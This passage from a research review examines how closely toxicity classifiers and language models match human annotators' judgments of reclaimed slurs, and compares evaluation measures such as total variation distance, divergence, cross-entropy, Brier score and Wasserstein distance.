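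The paper reports F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that annotators called harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the model flagged). Without information about the author, the best F1 was 0.36 for insiders and 0.72 for outsiders. F1 depends heavily on how common harm is, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that the models performed much worse on insiders. A program that flagged every text would have an F1 of 0.27 for insiders and 0.90 for outsiders, and no model reached 0.90 with any prompt.

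The same problem affects the paper's most striking result, an F1 of at most 0.24 on the 464 texts that clearly imply an insider wrote them. Every recall figure for these texts is a multiple of one fifteenth, so apparently only 15 of them were harmful. Flagging all 464 would give an F1 of 0.06. False alarms were still a serious problem, as GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 280 of these texts when it was given no separate statement about the author.

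The share of texts that a model flagged is easier to compare with the annotators' answers. It equals the share that annotators called harmful, multiplied by the model's recall and divided by its precision. The table gives our estimates of this share.

| | Text only: insider set | Text only: outsider set | Author and examples: insider | Author and examples: outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
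| LLaMA 2 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Mistral | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Annotators | – | – | 0.16 | 0.82 |

In the text-only columns, the models had no information about the supposed author, so the shares would be equal if the texts were the same. They differ by 0.10 to 0.20, probably because the researchers scored 752 texts for insiders and only 641 for outsiders. Small differences between the last two columns therefore mean little.

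LLaMA 2 changed the most. With the author's identity and worked examples, its pooled distance from the annotators was 0.15 for insiders and almost zero for outsiders. Stating the identity without examples had much less effect, and LLaMA 2 flagged about 0.79 of the insider texts and 0.83 of the outsider texts. The near-perfect match for outsiders was only in overall rates. LLaMA 2's precision on outsider texts was 0.81, and annotators called 0.82 of all those texts harmful, so the texts it flagged were no more likely to be harmful than texts chosen at random.

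According to the paper's discussion, F1 fell by an average of 19.8% when the models were told that the author was an insider. But in the results table, GPT-3.5's F1 rose from about 0.30 to 0.39, and the other two models' scores barely changed.

Perspective received only the text and flagged about 28% of the outsider set. If it flagged a similar share of the insider set, its pooled distance was about 0.13 from the annotators' answers about insiders and 0.54 from their answers about outsiders. This is the opposite of the audit's n-word result. Perspective's low flagging rate puts it closer to the insider answers without any assumption about authors, whereas Dorn and colleagues suggest that language models treat all writers as outsiders. These figures count flags instead of averaging scores, so they can't be compared directly with an ATV.

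Another of their tests measured how much the choice of slur explained the harm scores. The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels, but at least 19% in the language models' scores when the models had only the text. The models' percentage fell as the prompts included more context.

### Newer systems and the audit's own posts

Chance and Chang, who co-wrote the audit, have since tested possible successors to Perspective on the same 300 posts. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compares four general language models, including GPT-4o, with four systems built for moderation. All eight are older than the best current models. Each system decided whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory, and its answers were compared with the annotators' majority vote.

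Agreement was low. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all posts. It was highest for the b-word, and nearly every system scored below zero for the n-word. Chance and Chang conclude that the systems serve Black users worst.

Disagreement among the annotators is another possible explanation. Chance and colleagues report Krippendorff's alphas for the same distinction of 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The n-word annotators agreed no better than chance, so their majority label may be largely arbitrary, and even an excellent system could not reliably predict it. The systems may still be worse at understanding Black speech, but these labels are too noisy to establish that. Flagging rates are better evidence of a problem. WildGuard, for example, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, though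 its developers designed it for requests to chatbots.

A second prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the model to assume the author was in-group. F1 rose for four systems and fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma's overall F1 rose the most, from 0.45 to 0.64. However, about 59% of the posts were labeled reclaimed by majority vote, so labeling every post "reclaimed" would give an F1 of 0.74.

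ShieldGemma gives a probability that a text violates its policy, so the change in its output is more like the distances in the audit. When its policy said that reclaimed language was allowed, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang describe this as a uniform drop that did not help the model tell the two apart. The averages moved 0.07 further apart, a small improvement, but the average for derogatory posts moved in the wrong direction.

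The prompt changed the definitions and the supposed author at the same time, so the experiment does not isolate the author's effect. It also never told the systems to suppose that the author was an outsider, so we can't compare the systems' shift with the annotators'.

*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes an entry in an Italian evaluation campaign. The entry combined a hate-speech model with a second model representing real users' social and linguistic context, but this did not improve the overall results for detecting reclaimed slurs.

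### Changing the raters

The next two studies compared people who belong to a targeted group with people who do not. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 testers tried to make a language model produce hate speech or stereotypes about particular groups, defined by race, gender or both. Other people then judged whether the model had broken a rule. Most of these raters belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers deliberately included some who did not.

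According to the paper's text, in-group raters judged a rule broken in 45% of cases and out-group raters in 30%, a pooled distance of 0.15. The results table gives 39% for out-group raters, which reduces the distance to 0.06. Even 39% is hard to reconcile with the separate results for hate speech and stereotypes. Out-group raters judged the rule broken in 41% of cases for each, and a combined rate cannot be lower than both its parts. A combined rate of 41% would make the distance 0.04.

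The separate results are safer to use. For hate speech, the rates were 50% and 41%, a statistically significant distance of 0.09. For stereotypes, they were 44% and 41%, a distance of 0.03 that could be due to chance. Only 17% of the dialogues had raters of both kinds, so part of either distance could reflect differences between the dialogues.

Weidinger and colleagues read the raters' explanations and found that in-group raters more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while out-group raters more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive statement. These differences partly cancel out in the overall rates.

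Goyal and colleagues found still smaller overall differences among their three pools of raters. For identity attacks, the control pool's share of yes answers was at most 0.025 below the LGBTQ pool's and at most 0.015 below the African American pool's. These limits follow from their odds ratios and hold whatever the underlying rate of yes answers.

| What changed | Pooled distance |
|---|---|
| Supposed author, gender-queer annotators | 0.67 |
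| Supposed author, the audit's three slurs | 0.15 to 0.30 |
| Raters, hate speech by a language model | 0.09 |
| Raters, stereotypes by a language model | 0.03 |
| LGBTQ and control raters, identity attacks | at most 0.025 |
| African American and control raters, identity attacks | at most 0.015 |

We can't conclude from these distances that the author's identity matters ten times as much as the rater's. The studies that varied the author used only texts with slurs, where authorship matters most, and the same people answered both questions, so they could easily guess the purpose of the comparison. Goyal and colleagues used news comments, a third of which they had selected without regard to either identity. The distances between rater groups are also more likely to miss disagreements that cancel out.

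In the Jigsaw study, which used a four-point toxicity scale, the control pool's average rating differed by at least one point from that of each of the other pools on about 12% of comments. Of these comments, 71% mentioned a relevant identity, compared with about 49% of comments on which the averages were identical.

Some of this disagreement is sampling error, since each pool had only five ratings per comment. If a population is evenly split over a yes-or-no question, two random panels of five will differ by at least 0.60 on 11% of texts. Comments about identity may divide raters within every pool more, which would also make the random differences larger. Comparing two panels from the same pool would show how much disagreement comes from sampling error, and only the rest could be due to the raters' identity.

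The paper gives Perspective's toxicity scores for twelve of the comments that divided the pools most, together with the share of each pool that called each comment toxic. These figures give an average total variation distance of 0.36 between Perspective and the control pool, and 0.52 between Perspective and the relevant specialized pool. Perspective was closer to the control pool on eight comments, closer to the specialized pool on three, and equally close to both on one.

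For instance, one comment sarcastically suggests that a man was "not brown enough" for people to call him a terrorist. All the control raters called it toxic, but none of the African American raters did. Perspective scored it 0.56, which is a distance of 0.44 from the control pool and 0.56 from the African American pool.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that Perspective would benefit from ratings by members of these communities. Twelve comments are weak support for this, especially because the researchers hand-picked them for extreme disagreement. Among 25,500 comments, chance alone could produce up to 50 on which all five raters in one pool say yes and all five in another say no. The researchers have published all 382,500 sets of ratings, so anyone with Perspective scores for the full collection could repeat the comparison on all of it.

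### Getting a label distribution from a language model

Perspective returns a score that we can subtract from a share of annotators. A language model normally returns words, so a researcher must first turn its answers into a distribution. There are three common methods:

- Read the token probabilities. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token, including "yes" and "no".
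- Collect many sampled answers and count them. A temperature setting controls how random the answers are.
- Ask the model to state the shares, such as "70% yes, 30% no".

These methods can give very different distances for the same model. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked models to predict how particular groups would answer opinion surveys. For sampling, they had the model write a sequence of 30 answers. In *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) used texts that annotators had labelled for offensiveness or abuse, and sampled each answer ten times. The table gives the average total variation distances from both papers.

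| Method | GPT-4, surveys | GPT-3.5, surveys | GPT-3.5, Brexit texts | GPT-3.5, abuse in conversations | GPT-3.5, offensive texts from several domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated shares | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Sampled answers | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Token probabilities | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Stating the shares was the best method for the surveys and the worst for offensive texts. A likely explanation is how much people agreed. Meister and colleagues chose many of their survey questions because groups disagreed about them, whereas the annotators of the offensive texts were unanimous on 69% of the Brexit texts, 86% of the conversations and 42% of the texts from several domains. The choice of model can't explain the reversal, because GPT-3.5 shows it too.

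Token probabilities tend to concentrate on one answer. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.99 but, when asked what share of annotators would choose each answer, states 70% for "no". If all annotators say no, the token probability is at a distance of 0.01 from them and the stated share at 0.30. If the annotators are evenly divided, the distances are 0.49 and 0.20. Pavlovic and Poesio likewise attribute most of the advantage of sampling to texts on which everyone agreed.

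Their temperature results fit this explanation. Raising the temperature from nearly 0 to 2, which adds randomness, reduced the distance from 0.26 to 0.22 on the collection where people disagreed most, but increased it from 0.08 to 0.10 on the one where they disagreed least.

Meister and colleagues also tested whether token probabilities reflect the information a model has. They told models the bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the bias, although the models reproduced it well when they wrote a sequence of flips or gave the percentages. A large distance based on token probabilities may therefore come from the method used to get a distribution from the model, and a study that reports only one method can't rule this out.

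### Predicting the answers of a demographic group

The benchmark by Meister and colleagues averages total variation distance over questions and groups, so its score is an ATV with more than two labels. One of its three datasets covers Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people in the United States, and another covers people in different countries. For the third, the researchers asked 346 people how likely they were to read particular books.

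They asked each model to answer as a member of a given group would, either with no further information or with that group's real answers to five similar questions. Including the real answers worked better for every model except GPT-3.5.

The benchmark includes several baselines that the slur audit lacks. Giving every answer the same probability results in a distance of 0.36, so GPT-4's token probabilities, at 0.55, are worse than a uniform guess. A perfect sampler, which draws 30 answers from the true distribution, has a distance of 0.115. On two of the datasets, people who tried to guess the groups' answers had a distance of 0.25, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4's stated shares. The researchers do not consider outperforming people here a great success, because people are known to be bad at guessing what their political opponents think.

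Models also exaggerated the differences between groups. When asked to answer as Democrats, they predicted that 13% of Democrats would be very unlikely to read a given book and 25% would be very likely to read it. The true figures were 33% and 12%. Giving the models real answers to similar questions reduced this error considerably.

The models in this benchmark are from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The benchmark also does not cover slurs. A researcher could ask a language model to predict what share of Black annotators would report a post if its author were Black, and what share would if the author were not. Perspective gives each post only one score, which limits how well it can fit both suppositions. The language model could give a different answer for each, so that limit would not apply.

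Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, assigned rater identities to models. For example, they told Gemini 2.0 Flash that it was a Black or a white annotator and asked it to find hate speech in machine-generated statements about Black people. They did the same for five other targeted groups. If half the statements about each group were hateful, switching the persona from an outsider to a member of that group would change the share that Gemini flagged by at most 0.05.

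That is about as small as the differences between real groups of raters in the other studies, but it does not show that the personas imitate real people. The reference labels came from crowd workers, whom the researchers did not match to the targeted groups. Gemini also had a higher F1 for all six groups with no persona than with these simple ones. Longer, more detailed personas usually improved the results, but with them the white persona did better than the Black persona on statements about Black people.

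### Differences inside a group

A group's average may reflect the answers of few of its members, so a classifier could match it exactly and still disagree with many of them on a typical post. From the audit's label counts and alphas, we estimate that two randomly chosen n-word annotators disagreed on about 30% of the posts when they supposed the author was an insider, and about 53% when they supposed the author was an outsider.

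How a group is defined also affects its average. Dorn and colleagues defined the in-group separately for each slur, so lesbians are the in-group for a slur against lesbians. But they recruited annotators from the broader gender-queer community. Of the four annotators who gave details, all identified with "queer", two with the slur against lesbians, and one with a slur against trans people. Some annotators were therefore judging slurs against a related group rather than their own. One person interviewed in the audit felt they were doing the same.

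People can also belong to several groups at once, but Goyal and colleagues put each rater in only one pool and asked the recruiting company to limit the overlap. Up to 20.1% of the LGBTQ pool could be African American, and up to 6.75% of the African American pool could be LGBTQ. A Black lesbian's ratings count only towards whichever pool the company put her in. This keeps the pools separate for statistical tests, but the pool averages don't show whether Black lesbians judge text differently from white lesbians or straight Black women.

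*Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with finer groups of human annotators: white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. But "non-white" combines people who face very different slurs. Dividing the groups further would help, but each group would have fewer raters, which would raise the sampling floor.

When groups differ in size, a classifier trained on the average of a mixed pool will be closest to the largest group. Suppose 60% of insiders and 30% of outsiders would report a text, and insiders make up 10% of the pool. The pool's average is 0.33, so a classifier that predicts it perfectly is 0.27 from the insiders and 0.03 from the outsiders. Fleisig and colleagues cite earlier research which found that combined labels were closer to white annotators' opinions because typical pools contain few Black annotators.

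The other problem is that measured distances tend to be larger for groups with fewer raters. If both groups are evenly divided over a text and a classifier correctly gives it 0.50, the expected distance is 0.19 from five insiders but only 0.06 from 50 outsiders. The classifier would appear to fit the outsiders better, although it fits both groups equally well. Researchers can avoid this by repeatedly drawing panels of five from the larger group. They also need enough insiders for every text. With five random raters per text, a group that makes up a tenth of the pool has no members rating 59% of the texts.

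### Combinations that remain untested

These studies fill only the top row of the earlier table of raters and authors. As in the audit, Dorn and colleagues had only members of the targeted communities rate the text.

The rater studies don't fill the bottom row. Goyal and colleagues showed raters news comments without saying who had written them, so each rater could imagine a different author. Weidinger and colleagues had people judge a language model, which belongs to none of the groups its text was about.

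The closest evidence is Maarten Sap's 2019 experiment. Fleisig and colleagues report that telling annotators an author was probably Black made them less likely to find the text offensive. This effect is in the same direction as the audit's, but the experiment was about dialect rather than reclaimed slurs, and this result does not separate Black annotators from others.

The empty row matters for interpreting Perspective's n-word scores, which are closest to Black annotators' answers about outsiders. Non-Black annotators might make the same distinction between authors, or they might want to report the word no matter who uses it. If they would report it either way, Perspective's scores could be close to their judgments of both kinds of author, and the problem might be whose ratings it was trained on.

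To find out, researchers would need equal numbers of Black and non-Black annotators to judge the same posts under both suppositions. Giving each annotator only one supposition per post would make the study's purpose less obvious. The four ATVs would show whether changing the rater or the supposed author brings people's judgments closer to the classifier's, and whether the supposed author matters more to one group than to the other.

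## Total variation distance against other measures

Researchers also compare classifiers with annotators using divergences, squared errors, correlations and majority votes. These measures weigh errors differently, so the choice of measure can change which classifier scores better or which group a classifier fits best.

Suppose a classifier scores one post 0.99 when 90% of annotators would report it, and another post 0.59 when 50% would. The total variation distance is 0.09 for both posts, but some of the other measures give very different values for the two errors.

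| Measure | Share 0.90, score 0.99 | Share 0.50, score 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Squared difference | 0.0081 | 0.0081 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.144 | 0.016 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.180 | 0.077 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.470 | 0.710 |

### Divergence and the penalty for overconfidence

For a share p and a score q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

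p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For the first post, the "yes" term is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) = −0.086 and the "no" term is 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) = 0.230, for a total of 0.144. The "no" term is large because 10 in 100 annotators would leave the post up, while the score implies only 1. For the second post, the score implies that 41 in 100 would leave it up and the true number is 50, so the ratio is close to 1 and the divergence is small. The divergence mainly penalizes overconfidence. A score of 0.81 for the first post would also be 0.09 from the annotators' share, but its divergence would be only 0.031.

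Whether this penalty is useful depends on the consequences of an error. Suppose a platform removes both kinds of post, everyone who disagrees appeals, and the platform uses the scores to decide how many staff should handle appeals. Either error brings nine unexpected appeals per 100 people, which is what total variation distance measures. But the team for the first kind of post receives ten times the appeals it planned for, while the team for the second receives 22% more. Divergence is the better measure if the harm depends on the ratio of actual to planned appeals. It also suits a platform that acts without human review on scores close to 1, where it could easily overlook a small minority of objectors.

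The penalty also makes the divergence sensitive to a single careless answer. If one of six annotators clicks "yes" by mistake on a harmless post, the divergence is 0.33 when the classifier's score is 0.01, 0.70 when it is 0.001, and infinite when it is 0. The total variation distance barely changes between the first two scores, from 0.157 to 0.166.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue for divergence in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target rather than a noisy estimate of one right answer, so the measure should heavily penalize a model that gives almost no probability to an answer some annotators chose. They also favor divergence because it matches cross-entropy, the loss they used in training. Kohli sees that match as a reason to report other measures too, since a model trained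 to minimize divergence has an advantage when evaluated on it.

Singh and colleagues compared training on label shares with training on majority labels. For a politeness dataset with five labels, accuracy was 52.0% either way, but training on shares reduced the divergence from 0.430 to 0.361. This shows that a classifier can improve without a change in accuracy. They did not measure total variation distance, so the result does not show that divergence is a better measure. They report that divergence fell by an average of 32% over three datasets, but the figures in their results table average to 20%.

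Divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Singh and colleagues put the annotators' shares first, as in the formula above. If the order is reversed, the best prediction for shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is still an exact match, which has a divergence of 0. Singh and colleagues mistakenly state that it would be 1, 0 and 0, which has a reversed divergence of 0.51. The order does affect how omissions are treated. If a model gives zero probability to an answer that 10% of people chose, the divergence is infinite in the usual order but can be finite in the reversed one.

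Divergence also does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a classifier's divergences from two groups can differ greatly even when the groups disagree little. Suppose 80% of one group and 90% of another would report a post that a classifier scores 0.99. The total variation distances from the classifier are 0.19 and 0.09, which differ by 0.10, the same as the distance between the groups. The divergences are 0.429 and 0.144, which differ by 0.28, although the divergence between the two groups' answers is only 0.04.

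Jensen–Shannon distance keeps some of the extra penalty near 0 and 1 without these problems. It is the square root of the average divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, and with base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 to 1. It is symmetric and always finite, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, so it also limits the gap between two groups. However, a value such as 0.18 has no direct meaning in percentage points. Some papers leave out the square root or use natural logarithms, so published values may not be comparable.

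The total variation distance can't exceed the square root of half the divergence, so a published divergence gives an upper limit on it. The same limit applies to averages over texts. Kohli's best model had an average divergence of 0.136, so its average total variation distance was at most about 0.26.

### Cross-entropy favors groups that agree

Cross-entropy is the divergence plus the entropy of the annotators' answers, which measures how divided the annotators are. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.693 when half say yes. Because of this added entropy, cross-entropy ranks the two posts in the first table in the opposite order from divergence.

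The entropy is the same for two classifiers compared on the same answers, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Cross-entropy has an advantage here because the true share gives the best expected result even when only a few annotators label each text, whereas a more extreme score can give a better expected total variation distance.

However, cross-entropy can be badly misleading for comparing groups. Suppose a classifier scores a post 0.80, and 80% of group A and 100% of group B would report it. The score matches group A's share exactly, but the cross-entropy is 0.50 for group A and 0.22 for group B. For any score above 0.5, the group with the larger share of yes answers always has the lower cross-entropy. If Chance and colleagues had used cross-entropy in the slur audit, the supposition with the larger share of yes answers would have appeared to fit better on every post that Perspective scored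 above 0.5, however well the scores matched the shares.

Divergence removes this problem by subtracting the entropy, but small panels still inflate it. With six annotators and an evenly divided text, even a perfect classifier would have an average divergence of about 0.09. This sampling noise adds the same amount for every score, so it does not favor one classifier over another, but it makes a group with fewer annotators look further from the classifier.

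### Squared distance and large misses

The soft Brier score is the average squared difference between the classifier's probabilities and the annotators' shares. With two labels, some authors count the squared difference once, as in the table, and others sum it over both labels, which doubles the score.

Squaring gives more weight to large errors. An ATV of 0.20 corresponds to a mean squared difference of 0.04 if the classifier is off by 0.20 on every text, but 0.20 if it is completely wrong on one text in five and right on the rest. Squared distance is therefore preferable when one large error does more harm than several small ones. Researchers can also correct squared distance for sampling noise.

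Another advantage is that a squared distance can be split into parts with different causes. Kohli uses a standard decomposition that groups texts by the classifier's score:

squared distance = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared gap between each score and the average human share for texts with that score, so a lower value is better. Resolution is how much those average shares differ between scores. Uncertainty is how much the human shares vary across all texts.

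Suppose the human shares for four posts are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a classifier scores the first two 0.5 and the last two 0.9. The average shares for the two scores are 0.3 and 0.7, so both scores are 0.2 too high and reliability is 0.04. Resolution is also 0.04 and uncertainty is 0.05, which gives a squared distance of 0.05. Lowering every score by 0.2 would reduce this to 0.01, which remains because the classifier gives the same score to posts that people judged differently.

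Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective's scores are too high overall. Decomposing the slur audit's results could separate inflated scores from a failure to tell posts apart, which ATV combines in one number.

*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (Cui, Huang and Abeynayake, 2026) added the soft Brier score as a measure alongside cross-entropy and Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences over all labels). The paper describes the soft Brier score as sensitive to overconfidence, but the score is the same for both posts in the first table. It penalizes a large miss whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

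In their experiments, the choice of measure changed which system ranked best. They tested six systems, including two versions of their own, on four datasets about abusive, offensive or hateful language. One of their versions had the lowest cross-entropy and Brier score on all four datasets, but never the lowest Manhattan distance. On a set of 168 posts about Brexit, it ranked fifth of the six by Manhattan distance.

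That fifth place is not as bad as it sounds. Halving the Manhattan distances gives average total variation distances of 0.136 for this system and 0.118 for the best one, and the system's result typically varied by 0.012 between training runs. Most of the Brexit posts were not hateful, and absolute distance can favor scores near 0 on such posts even when a few people would call them hateful. However, Cui and colleagues chose the version of their system with the lowest cross-entropy on separate development data, which gave it an advantage on that measure.

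### The order of labels on a rating scale

Total variation distance ignores the order of labels, whereas Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability that has to move by how far it moves. Suppose the labels are "leave up", "warn" and "remove", in that order, with one step between neighbouring labels. Moving 0.10 of the probability from "leave up" gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.10 if it goes to "warn" and 0.20 if it goes to "remove", while the total variation distance is 0.10 either way.

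The difference is larger on long scales with few annotators. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which four people rated pairs of questions from −5 to 5 for how closely they matched in meaning. One pair asks whether you have seen "an alien craft" and whether you have ever seen "an alien". The ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5. A model that gave probabilities of 0.25 to −2, 0.25 to 0 and 0.50 to 3 would capture the split fairly well, but its total variation distance would be 1 because it gave no probability to any rating the annotators chose. A model that put everything on −5 would have the same distance. The Wasserstein distances are 1.25 for the first model and 6.25 for the second, which reflects how much better the first is.

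Wasserstein distance assumes that researchers know how far apart the labels are. Counting every step as equal may be wrong if raters treat the step from "not toxic" to "slightly toxic" as larger than the next one. The maximum distance also depends on the length of the scale, so distances from different datasets can't be compared directly, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge. The best systems had distances of 0.746 on a sarcasm scale from 1 to 6 and 0.983 on the scale from −5 to 5. Dividing by the lengths of the scales gives 0.15 and 0.10, which makes the sarcasm distance the larger of the two.

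Wasserstein distance equals total variation distance when the only labels are yes and no, set one step apart. Using it would therefore make no difference in the slur audit, but it would suit the four-point toxicity ratings that Goyal and colleagues collected.

### Correlation and majority votes

Correlation measures whether a classifier's scores rise and fall with the annotators' shares. If the shares for three posts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the scores are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the correlation is 1, although the ATV is 0.60. Correlation is enough for a moderator who reads the worst posts first, since only the order matters. But a platform that removes everything scored above 0.5 would remove all three posts, even though most people would keep each one.

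Correlation ignores the overall level of scores, which is useful when scores may be inflated but hides some differences between groups. If annotators' shares rose by 0.30 on every post when they supposed an outsider had written it, their correlation with Perspective would not change.

Kohli's experiments show that correlation can also reveal a weakness that divergence misses. He correlated the entropy of each model's predictions with the entropy of the annotators' answers, to test whether the model was uncertain about the texts that annotators disagreed on. He compared models trained on majority labels, on real label shares and on "smoothed" labels, which give the majority label a probability of 0.8 and the other two possible labels 0.1 each on every text.

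| Training labels | Average divergence | Correlation of entropies |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.226 | 0.49 |
| Smoothed | 0.177 | 0.46 |
| Real shares | 0.136 | 0.64 |

Smoothing reduced the divergence by making the model less confident about every text, but it didn't help the model identify the texts that divide people. Stronger smoothing gave a lower divergence than real shares on the most divisive third of the texts (0.143 compared with 0.167), but more than twice the divergence on the clearest third (0.265 compared with 0.121).

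Like a comparison of variances, however, a correlation of entropies can be perfect even if the model predicts the wrong side every time.

Accuracy and F1 compare a classifier's decisions with the majority vote. They are appropriate if a platform will act only on a yes or no and has decided that the majority should prevail. But they can favor the worse estimate of people's opinions. If 55% of people would report a post, a score of 0.95 counts as correct and a score of 0.45 as wrong, even though 0.95 is 0.40 away from that share and 0.45 is only 0.10 away.

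It is also easy to score well on them when one label is rare. In the whole Brexit collection, posts without hate speech outnumber the others by almost ten to one. If the test posts have the same balance, a classifier that labels every post as not hate speech would be right about 91% of the time. Only one of the six systems that Cui and colleagues compared did better.

### Manhattan distance in a shared task

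LeWiDi (Learning with Disagreements) is a series of competitions in which teams predict how annotators will answer. Earlier editions used cross-entropy to score predicted distributions, but the 2025 edition replaced it with Manhattan distance for unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for rating scales. The organizers, Leonardelli and colleagues, base the change on *Soft Metrics for Evaluation with Disagreements* (2024) by Giulia Rizzi and colleagues. According to the organizers, Rizzi and colleagues showed that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and found Manhattan and Euclidean distance more suitable for two labels. Rizzi and colleagues also warned that the measures they examined had limits for fair comparisons with more than two labels.

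Cross-entropy can make a perfect prediction look worse than one that is wrong by 0.40. A perfect prediction for a text that divides annotators evenly has a cross-entropy of 0.69, while a score of 0.60 for a text on which everyone says yes has a cross-entropy of 0.51.

With two labels, Manhattan distance is twice the total variation distance and Euclidean distance is about 1.41 times the total variation distance, so all three rank classifiers identically when averaged over texts. Five of the eight people who wrote the 2024 paper also organized the 2025 competition, so the competition's adoption of Manhattan distance is not an independent endorsement. Leonardelli and colleagues call the new measures "intuitive and robust" but do not report how cross-entropy would have ranked the teams.

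In one task, systems had to predict what share of annotators would find a reply on Twitter or Reddit ironic. The collection covers nine languages and has about five annotators per reply.

| System | Average Manhattan distance | Average total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 0.211 |
| PromotionGo | 0.428 | 0.214 |
| Most frequent distribution for every reply | 0.518 | 0.259 |
| Random predictions | 0.687 | 0.344 |

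Halving the distances is correct only if the organizers added up the differences for both labels. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a paper by one of the competing teams, defines the measure as that sum. The random baseline's distance of 0.687 supports this definition. If the measure counted only one label, a score drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 would have an expected distance of at most 0.5 from any share.

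PromotionGo trained directly on the absolute differences and was statistically tied for first place. This training loss may have helped, but the team also added translated and reworded examples and averaged several models, so the result does not isolate the effect of the loss. Opt-ICL did equally well by predicting individual annotators' answers and combining them into shares.

The best system's distance was 0.211, only 0.048 lower than the constant baseline's. But the sampling floor for five annotators is 0.12 on replies that 10% of people find ironic and 0.19 on evenly divided ones. Much of the 0.211 could therefore be sampling noise, and 0.048 could be a large part of the improvement that was possible.

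### Testing whether a model can stand in for an annotator

A distance has no built-in threshold for what counts as small enough. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces the distance with a pass-or-fail test of whether a language model could take one annotator's place.

The test draws a random sample of texts, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each. It replaces one of the three with the model's label and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the panels with and without the model. Alpha may be lower with the model by up to 10% of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the human alpha. The permitted loss is therefore 0.04 when the human alpha is 0.60 and 0.08 when it is 0.20. The model passes if the loss stays within the limit in about 95% of many repetitions.

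Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, although not every model could handle every dataset. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with one standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. No model passed on a hate-speech dataset where the human alpha was 0.53.

Researchers can also run the test separately for each group of annotators. Omar and colleagues used the same 350 chatbot conversations and 123 raters as Pandita and colleagues, and divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed with all raters together, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini-3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in three groups.

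All these failures were narrow, and a model that must pass 13 tests is more likely to fail one by chance. Latinx raters also had the highest alpha of any group, at 0.25, which gives a model less room for error. In eight of the 13 groups, alpha was below 0.20, the minimum Omar and colleagues recommend for a meaningful result. The experiment shows that a pooled test can hide a group's disagreement with a model, but it is weak evidence that these models serve Latinx users worse.

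A model can also do well on the test without having a low total variation distance. The model gives each text a single label, so its output cannot reflect disagreement among people about that text. Always choosing the majority's answer tends to raise agreement, and the standard test accepts this even though the minority view is lost. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter variant that also fails a model for raising agreement too much, but it needs far more data. In simulations with 300 texts, a model exactly as noisy as the human annotators passed the stricter variant only 52% of the time.

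Applying the test to the slur audit would require turning Perspective's scores into yes-or-no labels. The test would also be unsuitable for the n-word under the out-group supposition, where alpha was −0.06, because Omar and colleagues found in simulations that random labels can pass when the human alpha is below 0.1.

### Which group does the classifier fit?

The measures can lead to opposite conclusions when researchers compare groups. Suppose two groups judge the same four posts, and each group is large enough that sampling noise is negligible.

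| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's score | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Group A's share | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Group B's share | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The classifier's prediction is 0.20 too high for group A on every post. For group B, it is exactly right on three posts and 0.44 too high on the fourth.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Better fit | Question about each group |
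|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average total variation | 0.20 | 0.11 | B | How many percentage points separate the scores from the group's shares, on average? |
| Average Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.20 | 0.11 | B | How far apart are they if errors near 0 and 1 count for more? |
| Average Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.13 | 0.20 | A | How badly do the scores underestimate answers that some members give? |
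| Mean squared difference | 0.040 | 0.048 | A | How large are the errors if big misses count for more? |
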